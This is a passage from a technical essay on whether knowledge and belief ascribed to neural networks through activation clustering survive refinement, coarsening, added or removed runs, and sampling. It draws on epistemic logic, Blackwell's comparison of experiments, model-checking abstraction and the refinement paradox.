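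Bozzelli and colleagues prove the positive-occurrence rule for this wider notion by much the same induction. They also prove a converse for models in which an agent considers only finitely many points possible at a time. If every claim the rule covers carries over from a point in the old model to a point in the new one, the new model is a refinement of the old.

The wider notion allows for changes that no redrawing of cells can represent. *Refinement Quantified Logics of Knowledge and Belief for Multiple Agents*, by Hales, French and Davies, gives an example in which James, Rowan and Tim each hold one of three cards, coloured red, green and blue. Everyone knows that Tim's card is not blue, which leaves four possible deals. Tim asks an oracle whether Rowan has the red card, and hears the answer. James hears only the question. Rowan hears that Tim asked about either the red card or the green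 one, but not which. This is a refinement for Tim alone, because only he receives an answer, but the other two learn something about how his knowledge has changed. If Tim holds green and Rowan red, Tim now knows the whole deal, but he would not have known it after asking about green. To represent Rowan's uncertainty, the model needs two points with this deal, one where Tim knows it and one where he does not.

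Distributed knowledge does not always survive this more general kind of refinement. Suppose two people each see a different one of two coins, and the only ground fact in the model is whether the coins match. The model has four points, one for each way the coins can fall. Neither person knows whether the coins match, but together they do. A second model has just two points, one where the coins match and one where they don't, and neither person can tell them apart. If we pair points that agree on whether the coins match, all three conditions hold, so the models agree on every claim about individual knowledge. In the second model, however, the two people do not have distributed knowledge of whether the coins match. This cannot happen when we refine partitions over a fixed set of points.

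In *Modal Logic for Simulation, Refinement, and Mutual Ignorance*, van Ditmarsch, French and colleagues (2025) examine both directions. They prove that a simulation preserves every claim in which knowledge operators occur only negatively and, in particular, that coarsening preserves ignorance. They then add operators for "after every refinement" and "after every simulation", and another for what was true "originally", in a state of mutual factual ignorance. That state contains a point for every possible combination of ground facts, and no agent can tell any of the points apart. Every model is a refinement of this state. Agents know less in it than under the coarsest partition of our eight prompts, where the assistant still knows that there is an invoice.

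The paper gives sound and complete axioms for several combinations of these operators. Applying the axioms repeatedly turns any formula with the new operators into an ordinary formula without them. But the axioms are for models with arbitrary accessibility relations, in which the points that an agent considers possible need not form cells or include the actual point. Knowledge in an interpreted system requires equivalence relations, which divide points into cells. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues leave this extension to future research, although they note that Hales, French and Davies had already axiomatised refinement for equivalence relations. The remaining case is simulation. In *A Modal Logic for Simulation, Refinement and Mutual Ignorance*, the slides for a talk on the work, van Ditmarsch, French and colleagues report that one of their axioms for simulation is invalid for equivalence relations.

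Equivalence relations make the problem harder because an agent has the same knowledge at every point in its cell. Suppose one refinement would let the assistant know, at one point in its cell, that the invoice is paid, and another would let it know, at a different point, that the invoice is unpaid. With arbitrary relations, we can combine these into a refinement where the assistant considers it possible that it knows the first and also possible that it knows the second. We can't do this with cells, because the assistant would have to know both claims throughout the same cell. Hales and colleagues handle this by restricting their axioms to formulas that spell out in detail which of their parts are true. The positive-occurrence rule and its mirror image still hold in every model, including those with cells. We still lack a complete set of axioms for reasoning about all simulations at once.

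### When seeing less makes a system less secure

Van der Meyden (2012), in *Architectural Refinement and Notions of Intransitive Noninterference*, checked five definitions of security and found that, under three of them, a system never becomes less secure when its components can observe less. It seems obvious that this should be true under all five.

One of the paper's examples has three components: High, which has secrets; Low; and a Downgrader, which decides what to release to Low. Information may flow from High to the Downgrader and from the Downgrader to Low, but not directly from High to Low. Each definition of security limits what a component may learn about the others' actions. In three of the definitions, P-security, IP-security and TA-security, the limit depends only on which actions took place and in what order. If a component's observations stay within such a limit, less informative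 observations will too.

In the other two, TO-security and ITO-security, the maximum also depends on what the sender has observed. This is because TA-security permits a Downgrader to forward an email attachment from High without opening it, and so to release information it has never seen.

Suppose that when High acts, the Downgrader's display changes from 0 to 1. When the Downgrader acts, Low's display changes to 1 if High has already acted and otherwise stays at 0. This system satisfies both TO-security and ITO-security. If we blank the Downgrader's display, Low still finds out whether High acted before the Downgrader, but the Downgrader's record is the same whether or not High did. The system now violates both definitions, although no component sees more than before.

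Van der Meyden explains that these definitions set both lower and upper bounds on information, since the sender must have observed whatever the recipient can observe. In terms of knowledge, they roughly require that if Low knows that High has acted, then so does the Downgrader. Low's knowledge operator is negative here, because the "if" clause counts as negated, and the Downgrader's is positive. So coarsening Low's partition cannot make the claim false, but coarsening the Downgrader's can.

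The paper also shows that reducing observations is safe for all five definitions if each component can still use its new record to reconstruct its old record of everything it did and saw. The blank display fails this test because the Downgrader can no longer work out whether it would have shown 0 or 1.

The invoice example has a similar case. Suppose again that the user has the bank statement. The claim "if the user knows that the invoice is paid, so does the assistant" is true at every prompt when the assistant's partition is B. If we coarsen that partition to A, the claim becomes false at prompts 3 and 4, where the user knows that the invoice is paid and the assistant does not.

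## Does the result hold for belief and for mixed clusters?

The persistence theorem is about knowledge, which requires p to be true throughout the cell. Clusters of activations will often fail this requirement. K-means, for example, doesn't use p to form clusters, so a cluster where p is mostly true can easily include a few prompts where it is false. If p is true at 95 of the 100 prompts in a cluster, the network knows p at none of them. An analyst who finds this too strict may prefer to say that the network *believes* p.

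The usual way to make this precise is the Lockean thesis, which *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change* (2025) traces to the philosopher Foley. According to this thesis, it is rational to believe a statement if its probability passes a certain threshold. Zamir and Moses (2020), in *Probably Approximately Knowing*, supply the probability for interpreted systems: an agent's degree of belief in p is the probability of p given its local state. If all prompts have equal weight, this is the share of prompts in the current cell where p is true. (The weights are a new ingredient. Knowledge depends only on which points are in the cell, but degrees of belief also depend on how much each point counts.)

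Threshold belief does not always survive refinement.

### Splitting a cluster of 100 prompts

Suppose a cluster contains 100 equally weighted prompts and p is true at 95 of them. The network believes p if its degree of belief is at least 0.9. We now split the cluster in two.

| Cell | Prompts | p true at | Degree of belief in p | Believes p? | Best guess | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
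| Whole cluster | 100 | 95 | 0.95 | yes | p | 95 |
| Larger part | 94 | 94 | 1 | yes | p | 94 |
| Smaller part | 6 | 1 | 0.17 | no | not-p | 5 |

At the six prompts in the smaller part, the network believed p before the split and no longer does. Its best guess is now not-p, but it does not believe not-p, because p is false at five of the six prompts, and 5/6 (about 0.83) is just below the threshold for belief. The network has therefore lost a false belief at those five prompts and a true belief at the sixth.

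Some refinements reverse a belief. In an example from Zamir and Moses, Alice sends Bob two messages about a joint action, and each has a 10% chance of getting lost. Bob acts if he receives at least one, so the probability that he acts is 0.99. He also replies "yes" or "no" to say whether he is acting, and this reply has a 10% chance of getting lost too. If we leave the reply out of Alice's local state, her degree of belief that Bob is acting is 0.99. If we include it, her cell splits into three. She is certain that Bob is acting if she receives a "yes" and certain that he is not if she receives a "no", and her degree of belief stays at 0.99 if she receives nothing.

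Coarsening also affects belief differently from knowledge. It never gives an agent new knowledge of a ground fact, but merging the two parts of the cluster again makes the network believe p at five prompts where p is false. The difference matters because most definitions of lying refer to what the speaker believes.

In *Belief Revision from Probability*, Goodman and Salow (2023) compare theories of belief on five principles about how people's beliefs should change when they learn something they already believe, or at least do not disbelieve. Threshold belief satisfies only one of the five, and only if the threshold is above about 0.62. Under that principle, people who learn something they already believed should not switch from believing a statement to believing its negation.

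### What survives a split

The weighted average of the degrees of belief in the parts always equals the degree of belief in the whole. Here it is

> 94/100 × 1 + 6/100 × 1/6 = 0.95.

Zamir and Moses prove a more general version for agents that act. If a fact and an action are independent given the agent's local state, then the agent's average degree of belief in the fact when it performs the action equals the probability that the fact is true at that time.

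At least one part must then have a degree of belief of 0.95 or more, because numbers that are all below 0.95 cannot average 0.95. That part keeps the belief, but it may contain very few prompts. Suppose we raise the threshold to 0.95 and split off a single prompt where p is true. The remaining 99 prompts have a degree of belief of 94/99, or about 0.949, so the network loses its belief at all of them. Zamir and Moses show that the share of cases that keep the belief can be as small as we like.

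If the probability of p in the whole cluster is above the threshold, more prompts are guaranteed to keep the belief after a split. At a threshold of 0.9, a part loses the belief only if p is false at more than a tenth of its prompts. Since p is false at only five prompts, the parts that lose the belief contain fewer than 50 prompts in total, and at least 51 prompts keep it however we split the cluster. In Zamir and Moses's general form, if p has probability at least 1 − δε, then the degree of belief is at least 1 − ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Here ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.5.

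Different beliefs may survive in different parts. Suppose we split 100 prompts into halves, where p is false at eight prompts, all in the first half, and q is false at eight, all in the second. Before the split, the network believes p and believes q, to degree 0.92 each. It does not believe "p and q", which has probability 0.84, though a network that knows p and knows q always knows "p and q". After the split, the network no longer believes p in the first half or q in the second, so neither half preserves both beliefs. Goodman and Salow defend a more elaborate account, on which people believe everything that follows from their beliefs, and they find that it too allows cases where every possible discovery would make a person lose some belief.

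Splitting a cluster cannot lower the average accuracy of the best guess. In each part, the network can keep its guess for the whole cluster, and it changes that guess only where another does better. In the example, the number of correct guesses rises from 95 to 99. Accuracy improves only if the best guess changes in some part. If we split the cluster into halves with p true at 47 and 48 prompts, the best guess is p in both, and accuracy stays at 95 out of 100. More generally, *Revelation Control* (2026) states that finer information is worth strictly more exactly when no decision rule based on the coarser information is still optimal.

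### Blackwell's comparison of experiments

The result about guesses is a special case of a theorem in statistics. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, considers experiments whose outcomes carry information about which of several hypotheses is true. One experiment is more informative than another if it allows at least as good an expected result in every decision problem. Blackwell proves that the first experiment is more informative than the second whenever we can imitate the second by discarding detail from the first's outcome or adding noise to it. For two hypotheses, such as p and not-p, he also proves the converse. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953), he removes a restriction to experiments with finitely many outcomes.

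Green and Stokey (1978), in *Two Representations of Information Structures and Their Comparisons*, give the version for partitions. A finer partition is always at least as informative as a coarser one, whatever the decision-maker's goals, because merging cells only discards detail. But a more informative partition need not be finer. Green and Stokey prove only a partial converse, that any two sources ranked by Blackwell's criterion can be represented as a finer and a coarser partition of a suitably chosen set.

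In the invoice example, clustering D is more informative than A about whether the invoice is paid, although neither refines the other. Merging all of D's cells except {2,3} gives one cell with two paid invoices and another with two paid and four unpaid, the same mix as in A. If a correct answer scores one point, a wrong answer loses three, and not answering scores zero, the best policy is to answer only when certain, which scores four points under D and two under A. Yet at prompt 1 the assistant knows under A, but not under D, that the invoice is paid.

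In *Information Hierarchies*, Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica (2021) distinguish between an agent being more informed than another because its information is more accurate and because it knows everything the other knows. Only the second requires a finer partition. In *Comparisons of Signals* (2024), they ask when one source is more valuable than another regardless of the user's preferences and of what else the user can observe. Every outcome of the better source must either reveal the truth or refine the outcome of the other. D fails this test against A because its cell {1,5} contains both a paid and an unpaid invoice and overlaps two of A's cells. Someone who also learns whether the prompt is in {3,4} can combine this with A to tell in every case whether the invoice is paid, but with D would still confuse prompts 1 and 5.

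Blackwell's guarantee also holds only on average over prompts, so gains at some can offset losses at others. In the cluster of 100, the split corrects the network's guess at five prompts and makes it wrong at one. The higher overall accuracy does not help us determine whether the network lied in its answer to that one prompt.

### Belief as truth at the most plausible points

We can also define belief without probabilities. One standard approach ranks the points by plausibility. An agent believes p if p is true at the most plausible points in its cell. Van Benthem and Smets (2015) call these points the "best" worlds in *Dynamic Logics of Belief Change*. Friedman and Halpern generalise this approach in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems. Part I*.

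Refinement can reverse this kind of belief with only three points. Suppose an assistant might receive any of these invoices, listed from most to least plausible:

1. an ordinary invoice, which is paid;
2. an overdue invoice, which is unpaid;
3. an overdue invoice that the customer has just paid.

If all three points are in one cell, the assistant believes at each of them that the invoice is paid, because it is paid at the first point, which is the most plausible. Now we split the cell to separate the overdue invoices from the ordinary one. The second point is the most plausible in the overdue cell, so the assistant believes at both points in that cell that the invoice is unpaid. This belief is false at the third point, where the assistant's earlier belief was true.

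Refinement can also correct a mistake. Friedman and Halpern describe a small circuit and treat situations with fewer faulty components as more plausible. Suppose an engineer sets the three inputs to high, low and high. If the engineer's local state contains only the inputs, the most plausible situation has no faults, so the engineer believes that the circuit works. If the local state also contains the two outputs, and both are wrong, the engineer knows that something is faulty. The engineer also believes that one particular gate is to blame, because no other single fault would explain both outputs.

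If a new cell contains at least one of the old cell's most plausible points, the agent keeps all its beliefs there, because the most plausible points of the new cell were also among the most plausible points of the old one. Threshold belief does not guarantee this, as the example with p and q showed.

Safe belief, which is stronger than belief, survives every refinement. Pacuit (2011), in *Logic and Artificial Intelligence*, lists it between belief and knowledge. An agent safely believes p if p is true at every point in its cell that is at least as plausible as the actual one. Refinement can only remove points from this set. At the third invoice, the assistant's original belief was true but not safe, since the second invoice is more plausible and unpaid. But safe belief cannot represent a false belief, because the set always includes the actual point.

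### Why knowledge is different

An agent knows p when p holds at every point in its cell, so removing points from the cell cannot destroy that knowledge. Threshold belief requires p to hold at a large enough proportion of the points, and removing points can raise or lower that proportion, depending on which ones we remove. Plausibility-based belief depends on the highest-ranked points in the cell. If a split puts those points in another cell, the belief depends on the highest-ranked points that remain.

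A criterion in Blackwell's 1951 paper expresses the same difference in terms of averages. Let q be the probability of p in the current cell. When we refine the partition, the average of any convex function of q stays the same or rises. (A function is convex if its value at an average of two inputs is never more than the average of its values at those inputs.) The accuracy of the best guess about p is the larger of q and 1 − q, which is convex. To count knowledge, we can use the function that is 1 when q = 1 and 0 otherwise, which is also convex.

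The corresponding function for threshold belief is 1 when q is at least 0.9 and 0 otherwise, which is not convex. If we split a cell with q = 0.9 into equal halves with q = 0.8 and q = 1, the network goes from believing p on all of the cell's prompts to believing it on half of them. So refining a clustering can reduce even the total amount of belief in p, although it cannot reduce the total amount of knowledge.

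### Requiring pure cells

An analyst could restore the persistence theorem by ascribing a belief only when p is true throughout the cell, but belief would then be the same as knowledge.

*Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (2025) discusses Leitgeb's theory, which requires the probability of a believed statement to stay above the threshold after the agent learns anything that does not rule the statement out. Such a belief in p survives refinement at any point where p is true, because the new cell contains that point and so does not rule p out. With equally weighted prompts, this requirement also amounts to requiring pure cells. If a cell contains even one prompt where p is false, the agent could learn that the current prompt is either that one or one particular prompt where p is true. The probability of p would then be 1/2, which is below any reasonable threshold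 for belief. Mixed cells can pass if the weights are unequal, but at a threshold of 0.9, each prompt where p is true must have at least nine times the combined weight of all the prompts where p is false.

If knowledge requires a pure cluster, a single bad prompt can overturn a verdict of knowledge. Suppose p is true at all 100 prompts in a cluster, but each label has an independent 1% chance of being wrong. The chance that all 100 labels are right is only about 37%. For a cluster of 1,000 prompts, it is less than 1 in 20,000. A little noise in the activations can also overturn the verdict by pushing a prompt across the boundary between two clusters. An analyst can recheck the labels of the few apparent exceptions, but sampling error remains because prompts outside the set may include real exceptions.

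Threshold belief is much less sensitive to such errors. Suppose one prompt in a cluster of 100 is an exception and the threshold is 0.9. The network then believes p at all 100 prompts. Under any refinement it still believes p at at least 91 of them, because the part that contains the exception loses the belief only if it has fewer than ten prompts. Which prompts are in that part depends on the refinement, so the analyst cannot say in advance at which prompts the network will still believe p.

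## What if the abstraction also changes which runs are possible?

The persistence theorem compares two partitions of the same points, but a small model of a large system usually has different points as well. Merging states can give the model runs that the system never has, and a model built from a sample leaves out whatever the sample missed.

If the ground fact p keeps its truth value at the points the two models share, adding points can destroy knowledge of p but not create it, because the agent's cell either grows or stays the same. Removing points can only shrink the cell or leave it unchanged, so under the same condition it can create knowledge of p but not destroy it.

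Under clustering A, for example, the assistant knows at prompts 1 and 2 that the invoice is paid. If we add a ninth prompt with an unpaid invoice, and its activation vector falls in the cell {1,2}, the assistant no longer knows this at either prompt. If we instead remove prompts 5 to 8, the assistant knows at all four remaining prompts that the invoice is paid, because there are no unpaid invoices left.

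A new model can change both the cells and the points. In the table, "finer" and "coarser" describe how the new model divides the points it shares with the old one.

| | Points added | Points removed |
|---|---|---|
| Finer cells | knowledge can be gained or lost | knowledge can only be gained |
| Coarser cells | knowledge can only be lost | knowledge can be gained or lost |

When the two changes work against each other, the assistant can gain knowledge at some prompts and lose it at others. Suppose we refine A into B and add a case where the invoice is unpaid to B's cell {1}. The assistant now knows at prompt 3 that the invoice is paid, but no longer knows this at prompt 1. Or suppose we start with D, remove prompt 5, and merge the cells {2,3} and {4,6}. The assistant now knows at prompt 1 that the invoice is paid, because prompt 5 was the only unpaid case it couldn't distinguish from prompt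 1, but it no longer knows this at prompts 2 and 3.

A verdict of knowledge therefore carries over from a model to the real system if the model has coarser cells and extra points, as does a verdict of ignorance if the model has finer cells and fewer points.

### How merging states adds runs

Engineers sometimes add runs deliberately. A model checker is a program that tests whether a claim is true of a system by searching its states, but large systems have too many states to search. *Abstraction in model checking multi-agent systems* (Cohen, Dam and colleagues, 2009) shows how to shrink an interpreted system so that whatever the checker confirms about the smaller version is also true of the original.

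In their version of the model, each agent has a set of local states, a protocol that lists the actions available in each of them, and a rule for how its local state changes when the agents act. A global state consists of one local state for each agent. They build the smaller system, called a quotient, as follows:

1. Sort each agent's local states into groups, and treat each group as a single abstract state. Do the same for actions.
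2. Allow an abstract action in an abstract state if the protocol allows some action from that group in some state from that group.
3. Allow an abstract step between two groups if the original rule allows some step between their members.
4. Start the quotient in the groups that contain the original starting states.
5. Delete every proposition that is true in one global state and false in another that is merged with it.

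The new runs combine steps from different original runs. Suppose a network passes through the states a₁, b₁ and c₁ when an invoice is paid, and through a₂, b₂ and c₂ when it is unpaid. A database, which we treat as a second agent, records whether the invoice is paid. In the original system, the network always knows whether the invoice is paid. If we merge b₁ and b₂ into a single state b, the network can go from a₁ to b and then to c₂, even though the database records the invoice as paid. The states c₁ and c₂ are still separate, but each can now occur whether or not the invoice is paid. The network therefore no longer knows at the last step whether the invoice is paid.

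We can keep the proposition "the invoice is paid" here because we left the database's two states separate. If we merged those too, one abstract state would stand for both paid and unpaid invoices, so the proposition would have no definite truth value there and we would have to delete it.

### What carries over to the original system

Cohen and colleagues prove that the quotient simulates the original system. They pair each original global state with the abstract state that contains it. This pairing meets the "atoms" condition because the quotient keeps only propositions on which merged states agree, and the "forth" condition because identical local states always belong to the same group. Since these models also include time, every original starting state and step must have an abstract counterpart, which the construction provides.

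This lemma implies the preservation theorem: a formula is true in the original system if it is true in the quotient, uses only the remaining propositions, and belongs to the language ACTLK. ACTLK can express "agent i knows that" and "on every possible path", but allows negation only directly in front of a basic proposition. Knowledge operators therefore occur only positively, and the proof is much like that of the positive-occurrence rule, with extra cases for time.

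The theorem works in one direction only. If the checker finds that an agent knows something in the quotient, the agent also knows it in the original, but if it finds that the agent does not know it, that may be a result of the merging, and the agent may still know it in the original. Three-valued abstractions, described in a later section, can confirm ignorance as well. *Verification of agent knowledge in dynamic access control policies* (2014) uses the same one-way guarantee and calls the abstract model an over-approximation.

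The method can settle infinitely many cases at once. In one of Cohen and colleagues' examples, a sender repeatedly transmits a value over an unreliable channel until it receives an acknowledgement. The claim is that a sender with an acknowledgement knows that the receiver knows the value. To check this for a particular value d, they merge all the other values into "not d". This leaves the same protocol for sending a single bit, which a model checker can handle easily. Since d was arbitrary, the claim holds for any set of values, however large. Merging d with the others too would remove the proposition "the value is d", which the check needs.

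### A card game with no memory

Cohen and colleagues also apply the method to a two-player card game, with players here called Ann and Ben. The deck has ten red cards and ten black ones, numbered 1 to 10 in each colour, and each player receives nine. In every round both play a card. Red beats black, and the higher number wins if the colours match. Whoever wins the most rounds wins the game. The players remember every move, and a third agent keeps score.

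The claim to check is that if Ben receives only red cards, he knows that he will win and that Ann knows this too. Ann then has at most one red card, so she can work out that Ben has at least seven. At most one of those can be played against her red card, so Ben wins at least six of the nine rounds.

The full game has about 3 × 10¹⁸ reachable states, too many for the checker. Cohen and colleagues therefore ignore the numbers on the cards and the players' memory of the moves. A player's local state now records only how many red and black cards they still hold. When both players play the same colour, the abstract scorekeeper may give the point to either of them, so the abstract game has extra runs in which the lower card wins. The claim about Ben does not depend on who wins these rounds. It is true in the abstract game and therefore in the real one.

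Cohen and colleagues' definition of the abstract game seems to allow at most 1,210 reachable states, far fewer than the figure of about 5 million they give. With k cards left in each hand, there are at most (k + 1)² combinations of hands and 10 − k possible scores, and summing their product over every k gives 1,210.

They also give a claim, suggested by a reviewer, that is true in the full game but false in the abstract one. The claim is that if Ben receives only red cards, he will eventually know that he has won. In the full game, Ben remembers all the cards and can count his wins at the end. In the abstract game, his final local state is an empty hand whether he won or lost, so he does not know that he has won. He cannot know it earlier either, because nobody has won until the last round is over.

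So the abstract Ben knows at the start that he will win, but at the end he does not know that he won. Merging all his final states is enough to cause his ignorance at the end, even without the extra runs, because Ben can also lose in the real game.

### A sample can miss every witness

A set of test prompts has the opposite effect to a quotient, because it leaves out runs. If it leaves out every witness in a cell, the network will appear to know p when it does not.

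Suppose the prompts that a network might receive are divided into clusters, and p is false at 2% of the prompts in each cluster. Then the network doesn't know p in any cluster. We draw 1,000 prompts at random and, for simplicity, assume that they divide equally among the clusters.

| Number of clusters | Sampled prompts in each | Chance that a cluster's sample has no exceptions | Expected number of clusters where the network seems to know p |
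|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | about 2 in a billion | almost 0 |
| 10 | 100 | 13% | 1.3 |
| 100 | 10 | 82% | 82 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 98% | 980 |

With 1,000 clusters, the network seems to know p at about 980 prompts and not-p at the other 20, but all of these knowledge ascriptions are wrong. The persistence theorem still holds within the sample, where refining the clusters only adds knowledge. However, the added knowledge is relative to the 1,000 sampled prompts and disappears when we restore the other prompts.

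A larger sample helps, but it cannot prove knowledge over a population larger than the sample. If we see no exceptions among 299 randomly chosen prompts from a cluster, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the cluster's prompts are exceptions, but knowledge requires that there are none. Ignorance is easier to establish, because one correctly labelled exception is enough.

The same problem affects models of AI agents. In *ATLAS*, Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026) ran an agent that tries to break into deliberately vulnerable computers, 20 times on each of 12 machines. In the model they learned for one machine, every observed path leads to a successful break-in. But an agent that fails one time in twenty still has a 36% chance of succeeding 20 times in a row, so an analyst who read the model as a complete list of what can happen might wrongly conclude that success was certain.

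Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, calculate how many records are enough. Suppose there are r possible transitions between states, and each appears in a random record with probability at least q. Then

> (1/q) × ln(r/δ)

independent records will contain every transition with probability at least 1 − δ. For a coding agent with 51 transitions, q = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 693 records. The calculation gives no protection against transitions rarer than q, which may be just the ones that supply the witnesses.

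Researchers can also look for missing runs by generating unusual inputs. Ginn and colleagues added artificial strings to their training data before extracting a machine from a recurrent network. Without these strings, the extracted machines were up to 8 percentage points less accurate on the word-inflection and pronunciation datasets tested.

### The refinement paradox

Programmers remove runs for a different reason. A specification often permits several behaviours, and an implementation may choose among them. In the traditional theory, an implementation "refines" a specification if it does nothing the specification forbids. This kind of refinement removes permitted behaviours rather than splitting cells.

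Suppose a program has a hidden variable h and a visible variable v, each of which can be 0 or 1. The specification requires only that h stay unchanged and that v end up as 0 or 1. The programmer implements this by copying h into v.

| h | v | Permitted by the specification | Possible in the implementation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | yes | yes |
| 0 | 1 | yes | no |
| 1 | 0 | yes | no |
| 1 | 1 | yes | yes |

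The implementation does nothing that the specification forbids, yet it reveals the secret. Under the specification, an observer who sees v = 0 cannot tell whether h is 0 or 1. In the implementation, the same observer knows that h is 0. The observer's local state is the value of v in both cases, but the implementation has no runs in which v = 0 and h = 1. Morgan discusses this problem under its usual name, the refinement paradox, and McIver's *Secure stepwise refinement* presents it as a cut from four outcomes to two.

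The traditional theory can't detect the leak because it covers only properties of individual runs. The specification already permitted every run of the implementation, so the implementation keeps any property that each permitted run has. But ignorance depends on whether another run looks the same to the observer, so it is not a property of an individual run. Morgan also points out that an open choice in a specification can mean either that the implementer is free to decide or that the observer cannot predict the result. An implementer who makes the choice may remove the observer's uncertainty too.

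Morgan solves this by tracking a third variable, the "shadow" of h, which is the set of values h could still have, given everything the observer has seen. For every outcome of the implementation, the specification must have an outcome with the same v and h and a shadow that is no larger. Copying h into v fails this test because it shrinks the shadow from {0,1} to just the actual value of h. The new rule preserves claims in which knowledge operators occur only negatively, such as "the observer does not know that h is 0".

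Alur, Černý and Zdancewic (2006), in *Preserving Secrecy under Refinement*, allow for different observers and different secrets. A property is secret if the observer does not know in any run of interest whether it holds. An implementation preserves secrecy if, for each of its runs, the specification has a run that looks the same to the observer and from which the observer could conclude at least as much. To prove this, it is enough to show that the implementation produces only observations that the specification permits, and that it can simulate the specification with the same secret properties true at corresponding states. The simulation ensures that the implementation still has the runs that keep the observer from knowing the secret.

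Their definition also detects leaks that come from finer cells, such as the leak through lookup times in the cache example. They compare two versions of a Battleship program that must answer whether there is a ship on a given square. One version takes a shortcut if the row is empty, so an observer who can count its internal steps may learn about squares that nobody asked about. For an observer who cannot count the steps, the two versions are equally secret.

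An analyst who discards odd prompts before clustering makes the same kind of change as the programmer who copied h into v. For example, if the discarded prompts include the only forgeries with a blue stamp, a network whose state records only the stamp's colour will appear to know which receipts are genuine.

### Automata extracted from networks and agents

An automaton extracted from a network gives an exact coarsening only if the network's local state determines the automaton's state and the automaton's runs match the network's. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, a 2025 study of recurrent networks, comes close to meeting both conditions, closer than most methods do. It starts with a separate state for the activations after each input sequence, and merges two states when their activations can no longer be distinguished.

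Cho and colleagues build automata from an agent's behaviour rather than its activations, and each state is the agent's most recent action, such as "search" or "edit". Across twelve datasets, their automata have between 7 and 43 states and can follow at least 99.7% of the steps in new records, on average. But merging by last action adds runs. If one record has "read, search, edit" and another has "ask, search, stop", the automaton also allows "read, search, stop". Cho and colleagues then delete any transition that they saw only once, unless it is the only way out of its state, which removes runs. A verdict based on such an automaton could therefore be wrong in either direction.

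These automata also reveal little about any particular network. A single automaton built from the records of four language models on a customer-service benchmark could follow all four perfectly, and Cho and colleagues conclude that its structure depends more on the tools and tasks than on the model. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues also work from behaviour. They have a language model sort actions and observations into categories, then merge histories that lead to similar futures, so their states depend partly on another model's labels. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) approximates a network's input-output function without clustering, and bounds the error.

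Even a method that uses activations may not coarsen the intended partition. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory*, studied the language model GPT-OSS-20B as it solved mathematics problems. They compressed all the activation vectors computed so far at a middle layer into 128 numbers, used k-means to sort the results into 64 clusters, and merged these into 12 groups. The groups are a coarsening if the network's local state is its whole history at that layer. They may not be a coarsening if the local state is only the current vector, because two points with the same current vector but different histories could fall into different groups.

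Other errors come from the automaton's transitions. Ginn and colleagues cluster activations and also remove rare transitions that conflict with common ones. When the network takes a removed transition, the automaton either stops or moves to a state that does not match the network's activations. On new words, their automata inflected 38% to 99% correctly, depending on the language, and pronounced 6% to 60% correctly. These figures include the network's own mistakes, so they do not measure how closely the automaton follows the network. For example, the network reads from left to right and cannot tell how to pronounce the "c" in "cat" or "cent" before it sees the next letter.

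*Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) groups nearby activations and halves the permitted distance until the transitions are consistent. The resulting automaton reproduces every recorded trajectory, but its transitions are undefined wherever the recordings contain no example. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) describes the opposite error, in which an imprecise abstraction makes the automaton accept a word that the network rejects.

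We can avoid transition errors by using the clusters without the automaton. If we run the network, label each activation vector with its cluster, and check p at the points that occur, the clusters give an exact coarsening of the activation partition over those points. The model then contains only runs that the network produced, though sampling error remains.

### States that mix true and false

The knowledge clause still works when a merged state contains both paid and unpaid invoices. It is a mistake, though, to label the whole state "invoice paid" because the invoice is paid at most of its points. Cohen and colleagues' construction would delete the proposition instead.

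Such mixing can be common. X trained small transformers on a process with four hidden states and matched each of the four activation clusters to a hidden state. The matched state was correct at 49% of positions when the visible symbols revealed the hidden state clearly, 43% when they did so moderately well, and 29% when they barely did. An ideal observer of the same symbols would have been right at 56%, 52% and 38%. Better clustering therefore could not remove most of the mixing, which comes from the process itself.

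No clustering can give these transformers knowledge of the hidden state. Every hidden state can produce every visible symbol, and no sequence of symbols rules out any of the four states. The transformers receive only the symbols, so each of their possible activation vectors is compatible with all four states.

A finite sample can hide this completely. X's final test set contains 160 sequences of 40 symbols, or 6,400 points. If we divided these points so finely that each had its own cell, the transformer would count as knowing the hidden state at all 6,400 under the knowledge clause, even though it knows the hidden state at none of them when we consider the full set of possible runs.

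## What does a network know if its whole activation vector counts?

Clustering discards some of the detail in an activation vector. If we instead take the whole vector as the local state, we get the finest partition the vector allows, the neural counterpart of Halpern and Moses's complete-history view. Two prompts then share a cell only if they produce exactly the same vector. This almost never happens in a standard transformer, so the network counts as knowing nearly everything.

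### Different prompts, different vectors

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2026) studies decoder-only transformers. These networks split their input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and compute a vector for each token from that token and the ones before it. Only the last token's vector depends on the whole prompt, and the network uses it to predict the next token.

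The theorem, which first appeared in October 2025, is that the map from prompts to last-token vectors is almost surely injective. In other words, with probability one, no two prompts produce the same vector. It assumes that:

- the vocabulary and the maximum prompt length are finite, so there are finitely many prompts;
- every component of the network is real-analytic, which means that near any point a convergent power series describes it;
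- the initial parameters come from a random distribution with a density, such as the normal distribution;
- training consists of a finite number of gradient descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

The second assumption sounds restrictive, but all 18 of the models that Nikolaou and colleagues surveyed use real-analytic activation functions.

For the proof, let s and t be two different prompts, and let r(s; θ) be the last-token vector of s when the network has parameters θ. Let h(θ) be the squared distance between r(s; θ) and r(t; θ).

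1. Since h combines analytic components, it is analytic too. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which has no volume, just as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area.
2. To rule out the first possibility, we need one choice of θ that separates the prompts. If they differ in length or in their last token, we can set the parameters of all the layers to zero, so that the vector records only the last token and its position. If they differ earlier, we can make one attention head draw almost entirely on the first token where they differ.
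3. Random initial parameters therefore have probability zero of making s and t collide. There are only finitely many pairs of prompts, so the probability that any pair collides is also zero.
4. A gradient descent step is an analytic map on the parameters, and it is locally invertible except on a set of measure zero. It cannot squeeze a region with volume into a set without any. The parameters still have a density after each step, so the argument in step 3 also applies to the trained network.

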